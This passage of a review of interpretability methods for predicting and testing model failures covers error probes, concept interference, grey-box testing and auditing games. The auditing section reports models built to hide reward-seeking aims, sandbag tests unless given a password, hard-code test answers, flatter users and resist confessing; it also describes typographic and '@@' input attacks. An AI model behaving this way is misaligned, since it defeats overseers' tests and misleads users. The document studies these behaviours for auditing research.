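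| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | A longer passage; a reworded request |

Counterfactual simulation was hardly needed on familiar inputs. Ordinary probes, trained on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be right, had AUC-ROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. But when the name question was reworded, the AUC-ROC of one such probe fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The probe had presumably learned signs of error specific to the original wording.

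Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changed settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. With the names of Chinese poets, its AUC-ROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for confidence.

In one experiment, confidence became a worse predictor of the model's errors as inputs became harder for the model. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country, then asked about a city in a different country. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the best of several confidence measures.

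| Country of the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC of confidence | AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| India | 85% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

The exception on familiar inputs was MMLU, where counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.785 and confidence had one of 0.810. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and researchers know hardly anything about how the model answers them beyond how it tracks the position of the option it has chosen. A model that is mistaken about the law can still give the letter that matches its wrong choice, and counterfactual simulation will then detect nothing unusual.

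When the researchers added a misleading fifth option, however, counterfactual simulation did better than confidence, scoring 0.810 against 0.770. The added option interfered with choosing among the options, the part of the process they understood. So a partial explanation can predict failures in the part it covers, even if the rest of the task is unexplained.

Directions with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, until the IIA was close to 1. Some directions in early layers had a strong effect on the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. In the bracket experiments, by contrast, a pattern was predictive without being causal.

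These AUC-ROCs come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors are often much rarer in use (4 percent of answers with the longer Harry Potter passages, for example), so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computing, since each new input requires runs on k familiar ones, so Huang and colleagues did not try it on a model with 70 billion weights. On a model with 13 billion, it had an AUC-ROC of 0.88 on the familiar city questions when they looked for the name of a country in the output. When they compared the first few tokens instead, the AUC-ROC fell to 0.61, no better than confidence. The answer is easy to look for when it is a country, but harder when the model writes a paragraph.

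### Predicting failures from angles

Counterfactual simulation works only on inputs that somebody already has. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would fail on before anyone wrote or ran the combined input. A developer might use such predictions to decide, for example, which questions to have translated into Russian.

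The idea comes from superposition, in which features share space by overlapping. If two features have strengths f₁ and f₂, and their directions have length 1 and meet at an angle θ, a simple readout of the first feature gives:

readout = f₁ + f₂ · cos θ

When two features both have a strength of 1, the readout is 1.1 if the cosine between them is 0.1 and 1.6 if it is 0.6. In theory, a good enough decoder can correct for the excess when few features are active at once. Lu and colleagues assume that real networks decode imperfectly and that features at narrow angles therefore cause more errors.

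They measure the overlap among the n features in a combination with a score called **compositional interference**:

CI = the largest value, over all features i, of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all the other features j. With two features, CI is half the size of the cosine:

- If the cosine is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, CI is 0.1/2 = 0.05.
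- If the cosine is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, CI is 0.6/2 = 0.30.

If three features have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the feature that overlaps most with the others has a sum of 0.2 + 0.6, so CI is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. The formula ignores the sign of the cosine, so features that point in opposite directions also count as interfering.

To estimate the directions, the researchers run the model on each concept separately. For the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", they record activations for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". From each, they then subtract the average activations for prompts of the same type. Without this step, the angle mostly reflects the types of prompt involved.

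### Commands, two-step questions and languages

Lu and colleagues first tested the score on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a model must turn into a sequence of actions. They trained small transformers of four widths on between 4 and 80 percent of the possible commands, then tested them on the rest. They ranked the commands by CI and measured how well the ranking predicted which ones the model would get wrong. They excluded models that got almost everything right or almost everything wrong as unsuitable for the comparison. The ranking beat the baseline for every remaining model.

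They then tried two kinds of question on larger language models. The first kind took two steps to answer, like the one about Orwell, and they kept only cases in which the model could answer each step separately. The second kind asked for facts in ten languages. To predict whether a model would know the capital of Spain when asked in Spanish, they compared its activations for the English question with the main directions in its activations for ordinary Spanish text.

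The table gives some of the results, with the failure rate as the baseline.

| Test | Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, trained on 4% of commands | Transformer of width 12 | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
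| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The score predicted failures better than the baseline in all ten languages on Llama-3.2-3B. Across two other models, it did better in 19 of 20 language-model pairs, with Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B the exception. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, whose training data included a lot of Chinese, may recall some facts directly in Chinese rather than through English. If so, the angle between the English fact and the Chinese language would not matter. This is plausible, but their experiments do not show how the model retrieves these facts.

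The researchers sorted the two-step questions by CI, divided them into groups and found a correlation of −0.855 between the groups' average interference and accuracy (the study's appendix gives the size as 0.885). For single questions, the correlation was only −0.210, so interference accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in whether an answer is right. Group averages can correlate almost perfectly even when accuracy rises only from, say, 15 percent in the worst group to 30 percent in the best. The score is therefore more useful for choosing a batch of difficult questions than for judging a single one.

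The result also depends on how the researchers prepare the activations. When they did not subtract averages on Llama-3.2-3B, the PR-AUC for two-step questions fell to 0.778, just below the baseline, and the correlation for single questions changed sign, to 0.178. For this model, they had identified the types of prompt by looking at plots of the activations. For the other models, they grouped the prompts automatically, which is a better test because it leaves less room for choice.

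A developer would need some combined inputs even for this method. Lu and colleagues used a tenth of their examples to choose the layer where they measured the angles. They also had to know that George Orwell wrote *1984* before they could construct the second step of the question about it. The method saves the effort of writing and running the other nine tenths, which could be considerable when each example needs a translator.

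It is less clear how much the angles reveal about a particular model. On SCAN, the researchers trained copies that differed only in their random seed, and kept the 75 that got less than 99 percent of the commands right. They then predicted each copy's failures using its own angles and those of each of the other 74. When they ranked the 75 predictions for each copy from worst to best, the one from its own angles came 42nd on average. It would have averaged 38th if it made no difference whose angles they used. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, so most of the predictive information seems to come from what the copies have in common, such as their training data.

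But that information reflects more than which words are common. In 11 of 13 SCAN settings, CI was more closely related to errors than the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together.

### Skills that work alone but fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes failures that are harder to predict from the parts. In this study, a skill is a block of 20 learned vectors that researchers place in front of the input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, and another swaps neighbouring digits:

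26647378 → 66473782 → 66747328

The researchers trained six such skills separately and then had the model apply two in a single run. They did the same with skills for editing a customer's name or an order total.

| Task and model | Both skills in one run | One skill per run |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
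| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

Someone who knew only that each skill worked almost perfectly would have made a very bad prediction about the pair. Knowing what each skill does was not enough either. On two models, the researchers retrained skills alongside fixed partner skills, and the pairs reached median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 percent. When they replaced each partner with a newly trained skill that did the same thing and was at least 90 percent accurate alone, the medians fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent. A description such as "this part swaps neighbouring digits" would be correct for both versions of the partner, but only the original worked in the pair.

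The errors did not suggest a common cause. With digits, most outputs matched neither skill's effect alone, and the rest more often matched the later skill's than the earlier one's. With records, the earlier edit survived in 60 to 72 percent of outputs and the later one in only 10 to 30 percent. The researchers copied activations from runs where the earlier digit skill worked into runs where it failed. This improved accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, but they found no single place in the network that explained the failures.

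These results need not conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who could predict failures from separate measurements of the parts, because the parts were learned differently. Lu and colleagues studied concepts that a model had learned together during its ordinary training, whereas the digit skills had never been combined with one another before the test. When the digit skills were combined with operations that the model already knew and that had appeared beside them in training, the median accuracy was 100 percent.

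The studies also differ in how much their results vary. A ranking is useful only if some combinations succeed and others fail, and Lu and colleagues set aside the SCAN models that failed on more than 80 percent of commands. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the two digit skills in each of the 27 pairs interfered with each other in every model. It would have been accurate to predict that nearly every pair would fail, but nobody could have learned this by testing the skills one at a time.

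Some failures may also be unrelated to the angle between two concepts. The researchers took a single skill and changed only the model's record of the input's position, as if 20 tokens separated the skill from the digits. The skill's effect almost disappeared in 63 of 66 cases. Such gaps do not occur in ordinary prompts, so it is hard to say how much position contributes to normal failures. Length cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained new skills to tolerate irrelevant material. On the smallest model, in 25 of 27 pairs, these skills still worked alongside a random block with the same length and scale as a second skill, but not alongside the second skill itself.

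A developer may be able to avoid these failures without predicting them. Running one skill at a time worked well but took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. This method requires the developer to know which steps a task involves. The researchers knew them here, but when a model answers an ordinary question, it combines concepts that nobody has listed.

### Detectors trained on past errors

Researchers can train a classifier on activations from answers they know to be right or wrong, even without an explanation of the task or a list of concepts. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) does this for YOLOv8n, a small network that draws boxes around objects in photographs and labels them. The paper uses one collection of everyday scenes and one of driving scenes.

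For each box, the classifier estimated the probability that the box was correct and the probabilities of several kinds of error. One version used the network's outputs and the box's size and position, and another also used activations. The version with activations detected errors better in 15 of 16 conditions. The conditions were combinations of four stages of training, two datasets and two pairs of random seeds, so they are not 16 independent experiments.

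Activations helped in all 16 conditions when the error was a box drawn around nothing, a duplicate box or a box in the wrong place, but in only two when the box was right and the label was wrong. They would therefore be of little help to a developer worried that a car's vision system might mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian.

The activations also made the estimated probabilities more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, in only 4 of the 16 conditions. A developer could use the detector to decide which boxes to check first, but a score of 0.3 may not mean a 30 percent chance of error. The detector also cannot flag an object that the network misses completely, because there is no box for it to examine.

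In medicine, a missed object may be a tumour. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, studied networks that mark cancers on medical scans. They judge each result by the Dice score:

Dice = 2 · (area marked by both the network and the expert) / (area marked by the network + area marked by the expert)

If the network and the expert each mark 100 pixels and 60 of these are the same, the score is 120/200, or 0.6. A result counts as a failure if its score is at or below a threshold set beforehand.

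Ma and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of the network and compared the features in successes and failures. On prostate scans, failures had fewer and weaker active features. The group averages differed by more than 1.8 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a difference of 1.8 would give an AUC-ROC of about 0.90. In one failure, features for the zones of the prostate were active as usual, but the feature for tumours was barely active.

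The phrase "feeling of error" comes from psychology, where it describes a person's unease about a mistaken answer. The measurements can be explained without anything like unease, because the detector may be responding to the difficulty of the scan. A small or faint tumour would probably activate fewer features and also be harder to outline. The detector would still help a doctor decide which scans to check.

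Their final detector is a classifier that uses the features from all six layers. In tests on prostate, pancreatic and brain cancer, it detected failures better than methods based on the network's output. It also ranks the features by how much they contribute to its predictions, which can suggest why the network failed on a scan. Two radiologists agreed with all the feature names the researchers showed them. But some of the most predictive features had no recognisable meaning, so the detector may correctly predict a failure without giving a reason a doctor can use.

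Both detectors need many labelled failures for training. Nakaya and colleagues set aside 1,500 labelled images from each dataset to build and test their classifier. Ma and colleagues collected failures from the data they had used to train and validate the network.

| Method | Knowledge of how the model solves the task | Known failures | A run on the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | At least one variable that the model uses | Only to choose settings | Yes, plus runs on familiar inputs |
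| Angles between concepts | None, but a list of the concepts to combine | Only to choose settings | No |
| Trained error detectors | None | Yes, as training data | Yes |

A hospital that is about to use its X-ray model on children for the first time has no record of the model's failures on them. A detector trained on the model's failures with adults might still work if both kinds of failure produce similar patterns in the model's activations. But Huang and colleagues' probes were also trained on labelled errors, and just rewording the question made one of them perform worse than guessing. The hospital would have to label some X-rays of children before it could rely on the detector's warnings.

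## Choosing tests with partial knowledge of the inside

A hospital testing a model on X-rays of children has to decide which images to collect and label. Each label takes a radiologist's time, so the hospital wants the images most likely to expose a mistake by the model. Partial knowledge of the model's internal workings may help the hospital choose them.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

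In **black-box testing**, testers choose inputs and examine outputs without using knowledge of the system's internals. In **white-box testing**, they know the internal structure well and can design tests for each part of it. In **grey-box testing**, they use partial knowledge of the internals to choose their tests. NIST, the US standards institute, lists grey-box testing in its glossary as *focused testing*, which assumes some knowledge of the internal structure, and white-box testing as *comprehensive testing*, which assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of it.

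The terms "white-box" and "grey-box" come from software engineering, where a tester who has the source code can read the program's rules. Having access to the inside of a neural network is different from knowing what it does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as access to the weights, activations and gradients, with permission to fine-tune the model, and grey-box access as access to only some internal information, such as activations. Researchers who download an open model have white-box access, but they understand only a little of what the weights do, so the tests they choose are grey-box in terms of what they understand.

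The same work adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how developers built and deployed a system. This can be as useful as a view of the inside, for example if it shows that the training data included no children.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests show how a system behaves, whatever anyone believes about its internal workings. Grey-box testers keep this advantage if they use their knowledge of the model's internals only to choose inputs and still judge the model by its outputs. A mistaken belief about the internals will then waste tests, but it won't make a correct answer count as a failure.

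### Why random tests miss rare failures

Suppose that one X-ray in 100,000 belongs to some unusual group, and the model misreads half of that group. The chance of a failure on a random image is:

p = 1/100,000 × 1/2 = 0.000005

The chance that n random tests reveal at least one failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects a fraction p of images, a hospital has to test about 3/p random images for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. When p is 1 in 200,000, that is 600,000 images. If the hospital tests 10,000, which is a large test set in medicine, the chance is only 5 percent.

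Suppose that evidence from inside the model narrows the search to 1 percent of all images. If the whole group lies within that 1 percent, one in 1,000 of those images belongs to the group, and the chance of a failure on each test rises to 0.0005. About 6,000 tests are then enough. If the evidence is misleading and the group lies elsewhere, the tests will miss it, however many the hospital runs.

| Number of tests | Random images | Targeted images, clue right | Targeted images, clue wrong |
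|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.3% | 26% | 0% |
| 6,000 | 3% | 95% | 0% |
| 60,000 | 26% | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| 600,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 0% |

Even an unreliable clue can be worth following. If it has a 10 percent chance of being right, 6,000 targeted tests have a 9.5 percent chance of finding a failure, about three times the chance with random tests.

Targeted tests are less useful if the hospital wants to show that the model is safe. If the model passes 6,000 random tests, its overall failure rate is probably below one in 2,000. If it passes 6,000 targeted tests, that limit applies only to the 1 percent of images that the hospital searched. The hospital needs both kinds of test if it wants to find failures and estimate how common they are.

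### Neuron coverage

An early way to use a network's internals in testing borrowed the idea of code coverage from ordinary software. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that run during the tests. Programmers measure it because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random tests would almost certainly miss this fault, because there are about 4.3 billion numbers of that length.

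Code coverage is no use for neural networks, because nearly the same code runs for every input. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated less than 10 percent of the neurons. They proposed a different measure:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold / all neurons

If a network has 1,000 neurons and the tests activate 600 of them, the coverage is 0.6.

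The testing program DeepXplore looks for inputs that raise this number and on which several separately trained networks disagree. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the input to detect an error. The program starts from an ordinary image and uses gradients to change it step by step toward both goals. In 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons, it found thousands of errors, on average about one per second on a laptop. One network for self-driving cars correctly turned left at a bend, but on a slightly darker version of the same picture it turned right, into the guardrail.

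These results don't show that coverage is a good guide, because the search for disagreements may account for most of them. An example from Pei and colleagues also shows a weakness of coverage. They imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they would be for a clown. Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so a photograph of a red car and another of an ordinary face would together cover both neurons without any test on a clown.

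Later studies found little connection between coverage and a network's quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with two measures of robustness, roughly how much an input can change before the answer does. On two collections of small images, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one measure, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the other. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) adds that researchers had mostly validated coverage measures on artificial inputs designed to fool networks. Success on those inputs is poor evidence that coverage helps find faults on natural images.

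Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined work by Yan and colleagues, who had found that tests chosen for coverage uncovered fewer defects than tests chosen with gradients alone. The 2022 paper's one finding in favour of coverage was that retraining a network on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-based tests had uncovered, so the two methods seem to find partly different faults.

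Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) examines NLC, one of the leading ones, and concludes that it is not a coverage criterion. NLC's values have no upper limit, so a tester cannot say what share of the network the tests have covered.

Neuron coverage requires full access to a network but hardly any understanding of it. It treats every neuron as equally worth testing, and a neuron's activation does not show that the network uses it correctly. The more successful examples start with some idea of what a particular part of the network does.

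### Tests derived from a mechanism

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and found neurons that responded to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. This suggested that CLIP might mistake a written name for the thing itself. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. Few ordinary photographs show an object labelled with the name of a different one, so a random test set would have been unlikely to reveal the problem.

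Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, derived a test from a much more detailed explanation. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of tokens and has to work out the lengths. It should start a new line if:

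characters so far + 1 space + length of the next word > line width

In one prompt, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space and the word added, the line would have 51 characters, so the word doesn't fit. The model gave a new line a probability of 0.79. If the next word were "tin", the line would have 46 characters, and the word would fit.

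The team traced the calculation through the model. Ten features represent the number of characters so far in the current line, and each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and later features combine the remaining space with the length of the next word. To check the first step, the team replaced the activations that represent the count with the average activations for other counts, which changed where the model broke the line.

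Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the important heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which are lists of changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", the symbols that mark the start of a section. The team predicted that in ordinary prose, too, these heads would attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break. They inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, and it disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. They call this a "visual illusion".

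The researchers tested 180 odd pairs of characters to see whether they would all have the same effect. Most moderately reduced the probability of a new line but left it as the most likely prediction. A few reduced it much more, and most of those were symbols used in code, such as ">>". Pairs that diverted the heads' attention more also tended to disrupt the prediction more, as the explanation implies. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

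A black-box tester could have tried the same 180 pairs and found the harmful ones without knowing anything about attention heads. The explanation was valuable because it gave the team the idea of inserting such symbols, which someone testing line breaks with ordinary prose would have had little reason to try.

Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, but it still suggests tests of the counting heads. It doesn't cover how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, so it suggests no tests for failures in that step. The explanation also took a lot of work to produce. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without tracing the features, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

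Adversarial Concept Search also uses a model's internals to choose tests, ranking combinations of concepts by the angles between them. It requires much less work for each new behaviour, but one cannot tell from a narrow angle what will go wrong.

### Auditing games

In the examples so far, researchers knew which behaviour they were investigating. In an **auditing game**, one group trains a model to have a flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can measure how well different methods find it. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a **model organism**, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

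In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who audited the model found the hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Because the training data alone contained plenty of evidence and there were so few teams, it is impossible to tell how much access to the weights helped.

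A later auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people could detect **sandbagging**, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, and classified only one model correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The probes were more informative than the transcripts, but they also raised false alarms about honest models.

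Games with human auditors are expensive, and nobody can play the same game twice. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some copies flatter users, and others quietly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

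The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right, so the results do not show how often a developer would have to follow up a false lead.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
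|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with another model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with another model writing the prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing the prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing the prompts | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. In user sampling, it generates the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, here one meant to make its answers more honest. The steered models' answers often described faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.

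The other internal tools did better than honesty steering, but how much they helped depended on how the flaw was planted. With the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent among models trained on documents, but made almost no difference among models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them, by 3.5 percentage points for one way of planting the flaw and 3.8 for the other.

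In one case, internal evidence led the agent to the right test. Some models expressed doubts about AI regulation when a user mentioned particular laws. Using chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 investigations of one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight of 16. But it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box methods in the table, prefilling and text completion with another model's prompts.

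In another case, the autoencoder provided a good clue, but the agent didn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Even when a tool supplies useful evidence, the investigator still has to work out what to test.

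Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. The best black-box methods in the comparison also had help from a second model. Still, the black-box methods need neither weights nor activations. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible and check that it outperforms simple methods such as prompting. The internal tools did not meet that standard on AuditBench.

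### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

An auditor may get the right answer by asking a model to explain itself, then wrongly credit a tool for inspecting its internals that was used at the same time. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "elicitation confounder" and presents a benchmark designed to remove it by controlling what the models say about themselves.

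The experiment used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a random rule that used between one and four of the ten. A third of the models learned to state their real rule, a third learned to state a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. A predictor based on GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

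| Help in addition to ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

A true explanation helped more than any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, the best tools used gradients, which measure how much a small change in each piece of information would change the answer. Relevance patching refines this method. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of features through the network, did not reliably help.

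To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that each tool gave to the pieces of information. Whether the rule used a piece of information accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but 2 percent or less in scores from sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder features could show that the model had represented the colour of a car, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

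Knowing which facts a model uses can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. If the model's decision depends on only three of those facts, eight tests, one for each combination of the three, reveal the whole rule. But if the interpretability tool has missed a fourth fact that matters, the model may pass all eight tests and still make mistakes on other cases.

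Relevance patching helped most when the predictor had few decisions to learn from. With three decisions instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points for the models with no explanation or a false one. It helped less with complicated rules. When a rule used four pieces of information, every method scored between 57 and 61 percent, although relevance patching still identified the relevant pieces much better than ten decisions alone. For numerical information, such as a car's price, the predictor also had to work out the thresholds at which the decision changed.

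An AI agent also spent about 25 hours trying to improve the tools. After 78 experiments, it had raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points over relevance patching. The models have just 2 billion weights and the rules are artificial, so a tool that works here may not work on a leading model, but one that fails on such simple rules is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

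All of these games assume that finding a planted flaw is similar to finding one that arose by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption by planting three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

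The versions behaved alike, but some were harder to audit. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an AI investigator identified the quirk in 41.1 percent of cases on average. The researchers then trained new models on the quirky models' answers. The new models showed the quirk about as often, but the investigator's success rate fell to 16.3 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent when the researchers added the quirk during one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might develop.

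The tools generally worked best when the investigator could compare the quirky model with the same model before it acquired the quirk, but a developer who suspects a natural flaw often has no clean version. Szablewski and colleagues used harmless quirks and models with only about 1 billion weights, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models. Still, their results are a good reason to distrust any tool that has succeeded on only one kind of planted flaw.

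Karvonen and colleagues suggest that natural behaviour is harder to explain than behaviour produced by narrow training because its cause is usually something in the prompt, so the relevant concept doesn't seem out of place. Narrow training on a secret word, for example, leaves that word active inside the model even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't fit the conversation.

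Defenders of these tools often say that people should use them to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses in other ways. Grey-box testing is based on the same idea. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a tool to form a hypothesis about why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data wrongly paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and guessing a cause this way is possible only after somebody has noticed the behaviour and can describe it.

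Black-box experiments are also becoming cheap. In the same study, an AI investigator typically tried 5 to 15 prompt edits for each surprising behaviour, and a full investigation cost about one or two dollars. At that price, an internal clue is worth the effort only if it saves many tests. It is more likely to be worthwhile when failures are very rare, when each test needs an expert's judgment, or when the model might recognise that it is being tested.

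### Three standards for an explanation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim is **falsifiable** if a specific test could prove it wrong. It is **reproducible** if researchers find the same mechanism on repeated attempts and it holds up when the inputs change. It is **predictive** if it says what the model will do under stated conditions before anyone has looked. They judge four families of methods by these standards:

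| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that experts chose, such as the signs of arthritis on a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on those concepts. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes, which makes claims about the model easy to test. But the concepts often do not transfer to another task or even another dataset.

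Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because their features depend on their training data. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests. Researchers found it using chatbot conversations, but it did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text. A tester who relied on this feature to choose tests could therefore be misled when the type of text changed.

The table is a useful warning, but it groups the ratings by family of methods, and the standards apply to particular claims. As with the bracket models, attention patterns did better than the table suggests when Gurnee and colleagues used them to predict that "@@" would disrupt line breaking. The prediction could easily have been wrong, and they checked it on text unlike the code where they had first seen the pattern. They had also confirmed other parts of the explanation by intervening in the model. All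 this made their evidence much stronger than a picture of the attention pattern alone.

Lee and colleagues also describe how the standards might lead to tests for a problem that nobody has reported. In their example, a translation model's training data contain only male doctors. Researchers could examine how the model represents professions and gender and, if the two overlap, write test sentences about women who are doctors. They could measure the overlap in several ways, including the angle between two groups of directions and the distance between two clouds of activations, but these measures can give different predictions about which sentences the model will get wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to commit to one measure before seeing the translations, because afterward they can always find one that seems to have predicted the errors.

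## What an incomplete explanation can rule out

One clear example is enough to show that a model has a flaw, but showing that it has none takes evidence about everything the model might do. If auditors search the hospital's X-ray model for hidden flaws before anyone uses it and find none, that should reassure the hospital only to the extent that the search was good.

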